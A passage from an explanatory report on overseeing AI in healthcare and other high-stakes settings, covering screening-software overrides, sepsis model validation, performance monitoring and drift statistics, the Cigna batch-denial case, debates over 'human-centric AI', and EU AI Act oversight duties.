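The share of overrides that turn out to be right is more informative but still easy to misread. In the Warren study it was 96%, because 2,307 of the 2,400 overrides were for women without cancer. But about 88% of the software's flags were for women without cancer, so a pair that overruled every flag without looking would have been right 88% of the time. The share also starts too high and falls later. A recalled woman has her tests within weeks, but a woman whose flag the panel dismissed may not learn that she has cancer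 until the next screen, so nearly every override looks correct after three months.

A service would learn more if it reported overrides in each direction separately, giving the number of cancers missed, the number of false alarms avoided, and how long it had followed the women. For overrides of the software's flags in the Warren study, those figures would be 93 cancers missed and 2,307 false alarms avoided after 39 months of follow-up.

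### Acting on the pattern

Several disagreements with the same cause are a better reason to change a threshold or retrain staff than a single striking case, especially if different kinds of evidence point to that cause. In the Warren study, 12 of the 21 readers who completed a survey said the software was unreliable because it flagged too many calcium deposits. This was only their opinion of one product, but Sossavi and colleagues classified the false alarms of a different product and also found that calcium deposits were a common cause, along with patches of dense tissue.

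The pattern of corrections can also help in choosing what to train readers on. In Sossavi and colleagues' study, second readers removed 63% of the false marks on large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those on harmless masses. Training readers to distrust marks on large calcium deposits would mostly repeat what they already knew, so examples of harmless masses would probably help them more.

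To reduce the number of correct flags that pairs dismiss, Warren and colleagues suggest that the software use earlier images, mark fewer irrelevant areas, and show the suspected type of cancer and a confidence value for each mark. They also suggest telling readers which of the software's flags turned out to be cancer. Earlier images would help if the pairs lacked information, and this feedback would help if they had the evidence but misjudged it. Neither would help much if the tumours were not visible at all.

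Small groups can produce patterns by chance. In the Warren study, sensitivity on images from Siemens machines was 5.7 percentage points lower with software as second reader than with two human readers. That group included only 35 cancers, so the difference came from two women. It still deserves attention because Siemens images made up only 0.9% of the software's training images, while about 16% of the machines in the national programme are from Siemens. A service with Siemens machines could review all the disagreements on their images, and a larger sample of the cases where the reader and the software agreed, until it had enough cancers to tell whether the difference is real.

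## Monitoring whether the system does what it is supposed to do

Investigating disagreements can show why a radiologist and a program differed over one woman's mammogram, but a service has to monitor the program to learn whether it is as accurate as it was last year, or as it was where the manufacturer tested it. Monitoring means measuring the program's performance regularly while it is in use, comparing the results with what it is supposed to achieve, and acting when they fall short.

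Buyers have to do much of this checking themselves, because testing before sale doesn't cover it. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) examined every AI medical device that the US regulator, the FDA, had cleared by early December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had evidence on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

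### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63 and a sensitivity of 33%, and that only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better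 than guessing and 1 is perfect. These figures imply that the model flagged nearly a fifth of all hospitalisations but missed two thirds of the sepsis cases.

Epic had reported much better performance. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise and of little clinical use. "Predicts sepsis" is therefore too vague an intended purpose, because it doesn't specify what counts as sepsis or how early the warning must come. Results also differed between hospitals. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of this first version gave AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

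Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which it tunes to each hospital's records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. To compare the health systems, they looked at the model's results at the threshold that would have caught 60% of sepsis cases in each.

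| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. But a hospital in Michigan that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught far fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. In the first hour the model gives no reliable score without a complete blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before one was available. If those patients count as missed, sensitivity in Michigan falls from 60% to about 42%.

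The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so the number of alerts depends on whether one counts visits or scores. In Michigan, about one in eight flagged visits involved sepsis, but staff would have to deal with 35 alerts for every one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts reduces the total but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

By August 2025, four years after the critical study, 95 healthcare organisations used the second version and more than 100 still used the first. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the model on its own patients.

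### The parts of a monitoring system

A breast screening service could set up its monitoring like this:

| Part | What it involves | When it can reveal a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | A written list of the women, scanners and results it covers | Before purchase |
| Silent trial | The software scores live cases, but nobody who decides sees the output | Before the output affects anyone |
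| Input checks | Missing images, new scanners, women's ages | The same day |
| Output checks | The share of women flagged and the spread of scores | Within weeks |
| Calibration and accuracy | Predictions compared with outcomes, overall and by subgroup | After months or years |
| Users' behaviour | Reading times, overrides, and unaided performance | Within weeks or months |
| Alarm limits | Values, fixed in advance, that trigger an investigation | As soon as a result crosses one |
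| Authority to suspend | A named person who can switch the software off | When an alarm sounds |
| Fallback | A rehearsed way of working without the software | During rehearsals, and when someone switches it off |

A wrong setting does the least harm if it is found during a silent trial. In the Kelly study, a silent trial at two London services let the researchers raise the threshold before any of the software's flags could cause a needless recall. But a silent trial can't show how staff will respond to the output. The 93 correct flags that the London pairs later overruled would have counted as successes in such a trial.

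Wong and colleagues say that silently testing both versions would have been ideal in the 2026 sepsis study, but the hospitals could not do this because they already relied on the models for patient care. A silent trial therefore has to take place before staff depend on the system.

Input checks are quick because they don't have to wait for outcomes. Suppose a system receives 1,000 records a day, and a laboratory value is normally missing from 2% of them, or about 20. Chance would rarely produce more than 30, so a day with 60 points to a fault. In Allegheny County, where broken queries returned zeros, a similar count might have revealed a sudden rise in families with no recorded history. But if the queries had been broken from the first day, only a comparison with the original records would have exposed the error.

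Outputs are almost as quick to check. If the software flags 7% of 10,000 women a month, the monthly count should stay between about 650 and 750. A month with 800 flags shows that something has changed, but the change could be in the women, the scanners or the software.

Calibration requires outcomes. A model is calibrated if the events it predicts at 20% happen 20% of the time. To check this, a hospital groups patients with similar predictions and counts how many had the event. In this invented example, the disease has become about twice as common since the developers built the model:

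| Predicted risk | Patients | Events expected | Events observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 100 |
| 10% | 500 | 50 | 95 |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 69 |

The model still ranks patients correctly, so the AUC may not change, and a hospital that tracks only the AUC could miss the error. But a doctor who treats everyone with a predicted risk above 15% would leave the middle group untreated, although their real risk is 19%.

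*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a good overall result can also hide a local failure. If one scanner produces a tenth of a programme's images and the software's sensitivity on them drops from 90% to 60%, overall sensitivity falls only from 90% to 87%. To check for such failures, the 2026 sepsis study compared results by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Accuracy mostly followed how common sepsis was in each group, with no major departures found.

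Monitoring should measure users' behaviour separately from the software's performance, because staff can become careless even when the software hasn't changed. Override rates alone aren't enough to detect this, for the reasons given in the section on disagreements.

### How performance drifts

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in their relation to outcomes, that can make the system less accurate. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out that a model's behaviour can change without anyone modifying it, because of changes in patients, medical practice, equipment, coding systems or how common a disease is. These changes leave different traces:

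- A programme starts inviting younger women, whose breast tissue is often denser. The age records show this at once, but not whether the software copes with it.
- A clinic replaces a scanner, and the new images have a different contrast. Scores shift at that clinic and nowhere else.
- Screening stops for six months, so more women have cancer when it resumes. The software may rank them as well as before, but its predicted risks are now too low.
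- A new drug prevents complications in patients who used to be at high risk. The inputs look normal and so do the scores, but the predictions are too high.

The last kind, often called concept drift, is the hardest to catch early because it shows up only in the outcomes, not in the system's inputs or outputs.

A performance figure can change without drift. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a system for diagnosing COVID-19 that kept an AUC of about 0.70 over 19 weeks in use, ranging from 0.66 to 0.74 in different parts of that period. Whether a change of that size indicates drift depends on how many patients each figure is based on.

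### Why accuracy takes months to measure

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women a month, 0.6% of whom have cancer. That is 60 cancers. If the software flags 54 of them, its measured sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 60) ≈ 0.076

or 7.6 percentage points either way. A month's data therefore can't distinguish a sensitivity of 90% from one of 85%. To bring the margin down to 2.5 points, the programme needs

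1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.025² ≈ 553 cancers

which takes about nine months. Specificity is much easier to measure, because 9,940 women a month do not have cancer. At 94%, one month gives a margin of about half a point.

Nine months is also optimistic, because it assumes the programme learns about every cancer immediately. Cancers that both the reader and the software missed are found only later. In the Swiss study, most of these were found more than a year after screening.

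Frequent updates make the problem worse. With 60 cancers a month and updates as frequent as those in the German screening programme, a service would usually receive a new version before it had measured the old one to within 2.5 points.

### When errors should trigger an alarm

If a service tests its sensitivity every month and investigates whenever the result is significantly different from the target, it is likely to investigate false alarms. With a 5% false alarm rate per test, a system that has not changed has a 71% chance of at least one false alarm in two years. Because each month is tested separately, several slightly bad months in a row may never trigger an investigation.

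A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart avoids the second problem by adding up the evidence case by case:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + w)

Here S(t) is the running total after case *t*, and *w* is a weight that depends on whether the system was right. To test whether the error rate has risen from 10% to 15%, the weights are

- for an error, w = ln(0.15 / 0.10) = 0.405
- for a correct answer, w = ln(0.85 / 0.90) = −0.057

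An error is 1.5 times as likely at the higher error rate, so it counts heavily towards an alarm. A correct answer is only slightly less likely at that rate, so about seven are needed to cancel one error. The total starts at zero, and an error followed by three correct answers and another error brings it to 0.64. It can't fall below zero, because otherwise a long good period could push it so low that a later decline would go unnoticed.

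The service investigates when the total reaches a limit. In the screening example, each case is a woman with cancer and an error is a missed cancer, so the chart tests for a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85%. These are approximate averages, with 60 cancers a month:

| Limit | Time to a false alarm if sensitivity stays at 90% | Time to an alarm after it falls to 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,700 cancers (2.4 years) | 180 cancers (3 months) |
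| 4 | 5,300 cancers (7 years) | 260 cancers (4 months) |
| 5 | 15,000 cancers (21 years) | 340 cancers (6 months) |

Raising the limit makes false alarms much rarer but delays real ones. If the limit is raised from 3 to 5, the software misses about eight more cancers before the alarm. A limit of 3 leads to a needless investigation every two or three years, which seems a smaller harm. False alarms do more harm if a service runs dozens of charts and staff start to ignore them.

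Larger failures show up sooner. If sensitivity dropped to 70%, a chart with a limit of 4 would signal after about 50 cancers, or less than a month. Detection takes much longer for small groups, such as a scanner with only five cancers a month, where the same chart would need over four years to detect the fall to 85%.

The chart can include a case only once its outcome is known, so the months in the table do not include the wait for a diagnosis. A programme could shorten the wait by charting only cancers diagnosed within a year of screening. It would miss most of the later ones but could compare years on the same basis.

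*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls for methods of this general kind that have known error rates and need as few confirmed outcomes as possible. It describes current monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive. Deciding what to do when a limit is crossed is harder, and *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* says research still has to determine which measures should trigger action.

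### Who can switch the system off

An alarm is useless if nobody has to respond to it. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for the common situation in which nobody has a clear duty to monitor or correct a clinical AI system. The law may already apply, but the hospital, the vendor and the doctors can each assume one of the others is checking.

*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends a named clinical owner for each system, backed by a group that includes data scientists and safety staff. The hospital should also keep its own record of which version it is running. A vendor can supply updates and documents, but the hospital still decides whether to use the system.

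*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for describing human oversight, gives an example from radiology in which senior radiologists and safety teams can restrict or suspend the software and demand an update. It also lists ways their dashboards can fail, such as incomplete logs and averages that hide serious errors. One person on duty should be able to suspend the software first and explain afterwards, because a committee that meets every three months can't respond to a fault on a Friday evening.

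Suspending the software also requires enough radiologists to work without it. A service that had cut its staff to match the lighter workload in the MASAI trial would need about 79% more readings on the day it switched the software off. Unless it had radiologists in reserve or could borrow them, the person with authority to suspend the software would be under heavy pressure to leave it on.

A service can test its fallback by working without the software for a day and recording how long the queue becomes and how many cancers the readers find. This would also show whether readers have lost skill, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggested they might. The service can also take smaller steps than full suspension, such as returning to double reading for one scanner. Going back to the previous version of the software helps if an update caused the problem, but not if the women being screened or the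 machines have changed.

### When treatment changes the outcome

The calculations so far assume that the system's advice does not affect the outcome. This is nearly true in screening, because a biopsy does not cause or remove a cancer. But an alert in a hospital ward is meant to change the patient's outcome.

Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 20 of the 40 deteriorations. The records show 100 alerts and 20 deteriorations, so the model appears to have been right 20% of the time when it was actually right 40% of the time. If treatment had prevented all 40 deteriorations, the model would appear to have been wrong every time.

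Measured sensitivity also falls. If another ten patients deteriorate without being flagged, the model has actually identified 40 of 50 (80%), but the records show 20 of 30 (67%). A model retrained on these records would assign a 20% risk to patients like those flagged. Their scores might then fall below the threshold, and doctors would stop treating them.

The opposite bias is also possible. The sepsis study counted patients as having a suspected infection only if a doctor had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both, and a patient whose organs are failing for another reason may then count as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. They suggest the effect was small because the rate of sepsis did not change noticeably when the new version arrived, and the hospitals had already been using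 alerts from the old one.

Several remedies help, and each has a cost:

| Remedy | Why it helps | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Measure accuracy in a silent trial | No alert has influenced treatment | Patients go without a useful warning, and the result becomes outdated |
| Withhold a random share of alerts | Shows what happens without them | Some patients may come to harm |
| Have experts review the records | They can judge whether a treated patient was really at risk | Slow, and experts disagree |
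| Count treatment as a correct prediction | Patients saved by treatment no longer look like errors | Needless treatment looks like success |
| Adjust statistically for treatment | Uses existing records | Fails if doctors treated patients for reasons nobody recorded |

In the example above, if a hospital silenced the alerts for 100 flagged patients and doctors did not spot the danger themselves, about 40 of the patients would deteriorate. Treatment would have prevented about 20 of those deteriorations. The hospital would learn that the alarm is right about 40% of the time, give or take ten points. Withholding alerts is hard to justify once a hospital has good evidence that they help. While nobody knows whether they help, withholding them may be no worse than giving them to everyone.

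### Outcomes that nobody observes

Treatment changes an outcome, while some other decisions prevent anyone from observing it. The latter is called the selective labels problem, and it arose in the Dane County trial.

Suppose a tool rates 200 defendants as high risk. The judge releases 80 of them, of whom 20 offend, and detains the other 120. The observed rate of offending among those released is 25%. The true rate for all 200 could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the detained defendants would have offended, to 70%, if all of them would have. The judge probably did not choose the 80 at random. Perhaps they had jobs, or relatives who came to the hearing, and the tool did not have this information. In that case, the 25% understates the risk of the people who stayed in jail.

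Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), used differences between judges to get round part of this problem. If a court assigns cases more or less at random, lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 180 of those released offend. A strict judge releases 700 of 1,000, and 120 of those released offend. Researchers know how the lenient judge's 900 behaved, so they use the model to pick the 200 riskiest of them for detention. If 90 of those 200 offended, 90 offenders remain among the 700 still released, so the model has done better than the strict judge at the same release rate.

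This method can show what would happen if the model released fewer people than the lenient judge, but not if it released more, because it gives no information about people whom even that judge detained. It also measures only offending, though a judge may have been trying to prevent something else, such as violence in particular.

This problem is easier for insurers to solve. A company that investigates only the claims its software flags as suspicious never learns about fraud in the rest. It could also investigate a random sample of unflagged claims. If 1% of those were fraudulent, 300 investigations would find about three frauds and inconvenience about 297 honest customers. A court, however, could not randomly release people it considers dangerous, and a child welfare agency could not randomly leave children in homes it considers unsafe.

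### Language models with changing versions and free-text answers

A breast screening program produces a score that a later biopsy can confirm or contradict, whereas a language model may produce a page of text that is correct except for one invented allergy. Ko (2026), in *From principles to practice*, therefore recommends different controls for the two. The controls for predictive models include checks on calibration, thresholds and drift. Those for language models include traceable sources, checks for invented content, version management, and limits on what the model may write into a record or do by itself.

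A hospital can test each new version of the system on stored cases before doctors use it. Suppose the old version handles 170 of 200 stored cases acceptably and the new one handles 176. The new version might have fixed 16 cases and spoiled 10 others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 10 spoiled cases deserve a close look because doctors have learned to trust the system on cases like those. A hospital that reaches the model over the internet also needs to know when the vendor changes it, because earlier test results may not apply to the changed model.

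*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of testing at Canvas Medical, which sells health record software. The company compared seven versions of its Hyperscribe assistant in controlled experiments before release, and the median score rose from 84% to 95%. The scores came from rubrics, which list the points a good answer should contain. Several of the authors work for the company. The median is also a poor measure of rare failures, since a dangerous error in one note out of 50 would hardly change it.

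Once the model is in use, somebody has to read some of its answers. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes strict arrangements for doing this. A physician must rate every reply from Mo, an Alan Health chatbot, within 15 minutes. Staff monitor all responses from Therabot, a mental health chatbot, and contact patients if a response was inappropriate or someone may be in danger.

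Grow Therapy, a mental health company, has an AI coaching tool that has held more than 350,000 conversations with people between therapy sessions. The company chose not to have clinicians review every output. In *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026) argue that such review fails at that scale and may even reduce safety, because people can't stay vigilant. The company instead combines a design that tries to prevent harmful replies, automatic monitoring during conversations, and continuing evaluation by clinicians. This is an example of a human on the loop, though the account of how well it works comes from the company itself.

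Reading all 350,000 conversations at two minutes each would take nearly 12,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about seven people. If clinicians instead read a random 1,000 and found no serious fault, up to about 0.3% of all conversations, or roughly 1,000, could still contain one. Automatic monitoring can search every conversation, but only for the kinds of harm its designers expected.

*Alignment Plausibility* (2026) argues that these expectations are too narrow in mental health. Most monitoring looks for acute dangers such as talk of suicide, partly because they are visible and expose developers to lawsuits. But some harms develop over many conversations, none of which looks dangerous by itself. Someone who gradually stops seeing friends because a chatbot is easier to talk to might never trigger an alert. To find such harms, a provider would have to follow the same people for months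 and ask how they are doing, much as a supervisor follows a therapist's cases.

### How much monitoring takes place

Available figures suggest that monitoring is patchy. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored their AI systems after introducing them in 2024, and most of those had no continuous check for drift. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after deployment.

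*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), a short article on a health technology website, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. None of the studies reported a formal mechanism for continuing oversight by clinicians, although nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing. Yesil concludes that human oversight vanishes when the software goes live, but the finding as described doesn't support that. A study written around the time of a launch may not mention what the hospital did later, and 12 studies are a small sample. Yesil also doesn't name the review's authors or journal, which makes its methods hard to check. At most, the finding shows that the researchers who wrote the 12 studies did not treat continuing oversight as something to report.

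Hospitals that want to monitor their AI systems have little tested guidance. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a literature review, found 39 relevant sources. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. The only guideline included little about which measures or statistical methods to use. Most sources relied on familiar measures such as the AUC and sensitivity and gave few arguments for choosing them.

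## What "human-centric AI" is supposed to mean in practice

Governments, companies and universities often say that AI should be "human-centric" or "human-centred". *We're only human after all* (Ryan, 2025) counts more than 1,600 academic texts on the approach and 27 universities with laboratories for it. The phrase can mean that a person controls the system, that the system serves the people who use it, or that it serves the people it affects. An organisation can achieve one of these at the expense of another, so anyone checking a promise of human-centric AI needs to know which of them it covers.

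### Where the phrase comes from

In April 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. The group wanted AI to be human-centric, meaning that people should use it to serve humanity and the common good, and to improve human welfare and freedom. The first of its seven requirements was human agency and oversight, and the others included privacy, fairness and accountability.

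The European Union then used the phrase in its AI Act of 2024. The Act's recitals, introductory paragraphs that explain the legislators' aims, call for AI to be a human-centric technology that serves people as a tool and increases their well-being. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, still describes promoting "human-centric and trustworthy AI" as one of its aims. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves, so a hospital that fails to be human-centric breaks the law only if it also breaches one of the Act's articles.

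*Human-centricity in AI governance* argues that policymakers adapted the idea from human-centred design without thinking enough about how it would have to change. Human-centred design is a way of developing products by studying the people who use them. That works well for a kettle, because a badly designed kettle burns the person using it. When a court uses a risk score, the user is the judge, but most of the harm from a bad score falls on the defendant.

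Academic definitions vary just as much. *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes several. Riedl's requires only that designers be aware that an algorithm is part of a larger system that includes people. Xu's covers ethics and usability, but also technology that fully reflects human intelligence, which is a different goal. Landay's requires AI to centre on users, communities and society.

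### High automation with high control

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman gave the phrase a more precise meaning. Engineers had long used a list of ten levels by Sheridan and Verplank (1978), which runs from full human control to a computer that acts by itself. On such a list, any increase in automation reduces human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, treats automation and control as two separate scales and says that designers should usually aim for a high level of both. These examples apply his scheme to breast screening:

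| | Low human control | High human control |
|---|---|---|
| Low automation | A radiologist measures shadows by hand and must follow a fixed rule about whom to recall | A radiologist measures shadows by hand and decides whom to recall |
| High automation | The software recalls women, and the clinic can't see or change its threshold | The software measures shadows and compares them with earlier images, and the radiologist can inspect and change every result |

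*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), which restates the scheme, describes two ways to get the balance wrong. Over-automation combines high automation with low control, such as when the software recalls women by itself. Over-control is the reverse, such as when a radiologist spends an hour on measurements that software could make in seconds.

Any single action still involves a trade-off between automation and human control. The software either sends a recall letter without approval or it doesn't, and the five-level autonomy scale described at the start of this report distinguishes these cases. Shneiderman's scheme is more useful for a whole workflow, where a clinic can automate the measurements and keep control of the threshold, the recalls and the off switch.

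Controls also have to be usable. If a screen has an override button for each of 6,000 daily recommendations, one reviewer has less than five seconds for each, so the buttons provide less control than they seem to. Shneiderman's scales apply to the person operating the system and don't measure whether the woman affected by the decision is any better off.

### An insurer that denied claims in batches

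A case from health insurance shows how much the three meanings can differ. In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how the American insurer Cigna denied certain claims. Cigna had a list, called PXDX, of the tests and procedures it accepted for each diagnosis. An algorithm compared claims with the list and flagged mismatches. Medical directors, doctors employed by the insurer, then signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ..."

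According to company documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At three minutes per claim, the same work would have taken 15,000 hours, which is more than 40 doctors working full time for those two months.

One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, whose physician suspected a lack of vitamin D. A blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, calling the test "not medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test.

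Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the system automatically approved claims with correct diagnosis codes. It also said the reviews happened after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. When the reporters asked whether doctors could reject claims without examining them, the company called that description "incorrect" but declined to explain further.

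The report relies on internal documents and former employees, some anonymous. It does not show how many of the denials were wrong. A mismatch between test and diagnosis may well mean that the insurer had no duty to pay the claim, and nobody outside the company knows how many claims the same system approved. But former employees said that the doctors saw no patient records, and a doctor can't apply medical judgment to an unopened file in 1.2 seconds, whether or not the denial is correct.

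The batches made financial sense. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way, with a nurse and a medical director, could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. At a few hundred dollars each, individual reviews would have cost more than the denials saved. The company also estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial.

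| Meaning of "human-centric" | How the reported practice compares |
|---|---|
| A person controls the system | On paper, yes, since a doctor signed every denial. In practice, the doctors controlled very little |
| The system serves its users | Largely. The company saved money and its doctors cleared cases quickly, though two former doctors called the practice unfair to patients |
| The system serves those it affects | Not patients with valid claims, who had to pay or appeal |

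This system had a human in the loop in the narrow sense. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built it, disputes the last row of the table. He argues that everyone gains when insurers refuse unneeded care and costs fall. That may be true of patients on average, but it does not help someone with a valid claim whose file nobody read.

Less human control can also be better for patients. If software approves a correctly coded claim at once, as Cigna says PXDX did, the patient has no reason to want a doctor to check it first. Requiring human approval only for denials, rather than for every decision, would avoid delaying those payments and let doctors spend their time on the decisions where mistakes hurt patients.

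Investigations followed the publication of Rucker, Miller and Armstrong's *How Cigna saves millions by having its doctors reject claims*, according to a notice about the report. Maryland insurance officials had already told the reporters that the system, as described to them, raised "some red flags".

### Three objections to the phrase

Ryan's critique draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who studied how ideas about "the human" have changed through history. Ryan questions several assumptions behind human-centred AI, including that people are not already at the centre of AI and that more human control will reduce harmful bias. The Cigna case supports both doubts. People wrote the list, decided what it was for and signed the denials, so adding another person would not obviously have made the system fairer.

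The best way to defend human control is to explain when it works, rather than treat it as good in itself. Call workers in Allegheny County, for example, could check a faulty score against the original records. But a reviewer who sees one case at a time can't notice a bias that appears only across groups.

We can also criticise a narrow idea of "the human" without dropping the concept. *A plea for inhuman centred AI* (2024) draws on another French philosopher, Jean-François Lyotard, to criticise how people talk about human-centred AI, then proposes a richer version that takes account of human vulnerability. In an insurance office, that could mean designing the appeals process for someone who is ill and short of money.

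Guest's *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025) makes the more basic objection that all AI involves human thinking, so "human-centred" does not distinguish one kind of AI from another. RealKM's plain-language account (2026) describes AI as a set of relationships between people and tools in which thinking only appears to have moved to the tool. Guest thinks hiding the human part distorts our understanding of these systems. Cigna's letters, by contrast, concealed that the decisions came mostly from a list. They carried a doctor's signature, so patients would have assumed that a doctor had thought the decisions through.

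Even if Guest's premise is right, the phrase "human-centric" can be useful, because it can describe whose needs come first rather than whether people are involved. Every hospital has patients, but some arrange their work around patients' needs and others around the convenience of staff, and it makes sense to call the former more patient-centred. If an organisation doesn't say whose needs come first when they conflict, though, Guest is right that the phrase adds nothing.

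*Making sense of the human in human-centered AI* (2025) finds five features in how leading texts on the subject portray people: universalism, individualism, instrumentalism, psychologism and exceptionalism. Roughly, these texts describe a typical individual who has a mind with certain limits, uses tools to reach goals, and stands apart from the rest of nature. The article contrasts this with the work of the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, for whom human life is essentially political. On this view, people need a part in deciding how they live together, as well as tools that suit each of them.

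An insurer could interview 1,000 customers and learn that they all find its appeal form clear and polite. The form would be a success by the usual standards of design, but the customers would still have had no influence over which treatments are on the list, and improving the form wouldn't change that.

Individual protections still seem necessary, since a majority may accept a system that treats a few people badly. Van Terheyden won because he had a personal right to an outside review and didn't have to persuade other customers first. So political participation probably can't replace individual rights, but those rights may not be enough on their own. The article proposes to rethink human-centred AI with the help of philosophy, not to abandon it.

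### Human oversight in the AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III and certain AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Breast screening software would normally fall in the second group, as a medical device. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name (here, the manufacturer), from the deployer, which uses it (the screening service).

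Article 14 is about human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the current text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
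- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a safe halt

The article requires oversight measures to suit the risks and the system's autonomy, so a human on the loop can be enough, and a person doesn't have to approve each decision. The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can make exceptions for police and border control.

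Most of these abilities are easy to test. An inspector can ask a radiologist to override a flag or press the stop button. Resistance to automation bias is harder to test, because a person can know about the bias and still follow wrong advice. A hospital can prove that its staff took a course on automation bias, but attendance does not show that they catch more errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that it remains hard to define when oversight is "effective" or when people sufficiently understand a system's limits.

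The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and make sure any input data they control are relevant and representative. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

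So a screening service can't meet its duties just by buying compliant software. If the manufacturer provides an override button but the service schedules so many readings that its readers have no time to use it, the service has probably not given them the "necessary support".

After a high-risk system is sold, Article 72 requires its provider to collect and analyse data on how it performs in use. Article 73, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*, requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authorities as soon as it establishes a link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer learns of the incident. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*.

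These deadlines suit sudden failures better than slow ones. If a patient dies after software recommends ten times the right dose, the hospital knows that something has happened. But if a screening program gradually becomes less sensitive, each missed cancer looks like the ones that such programs miss every year. Nobody becomes aware of an incident until someone counts the missed cancers, so the reporting duty depends on the kind of monitoring described in the previous section.

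### Which duties apply now

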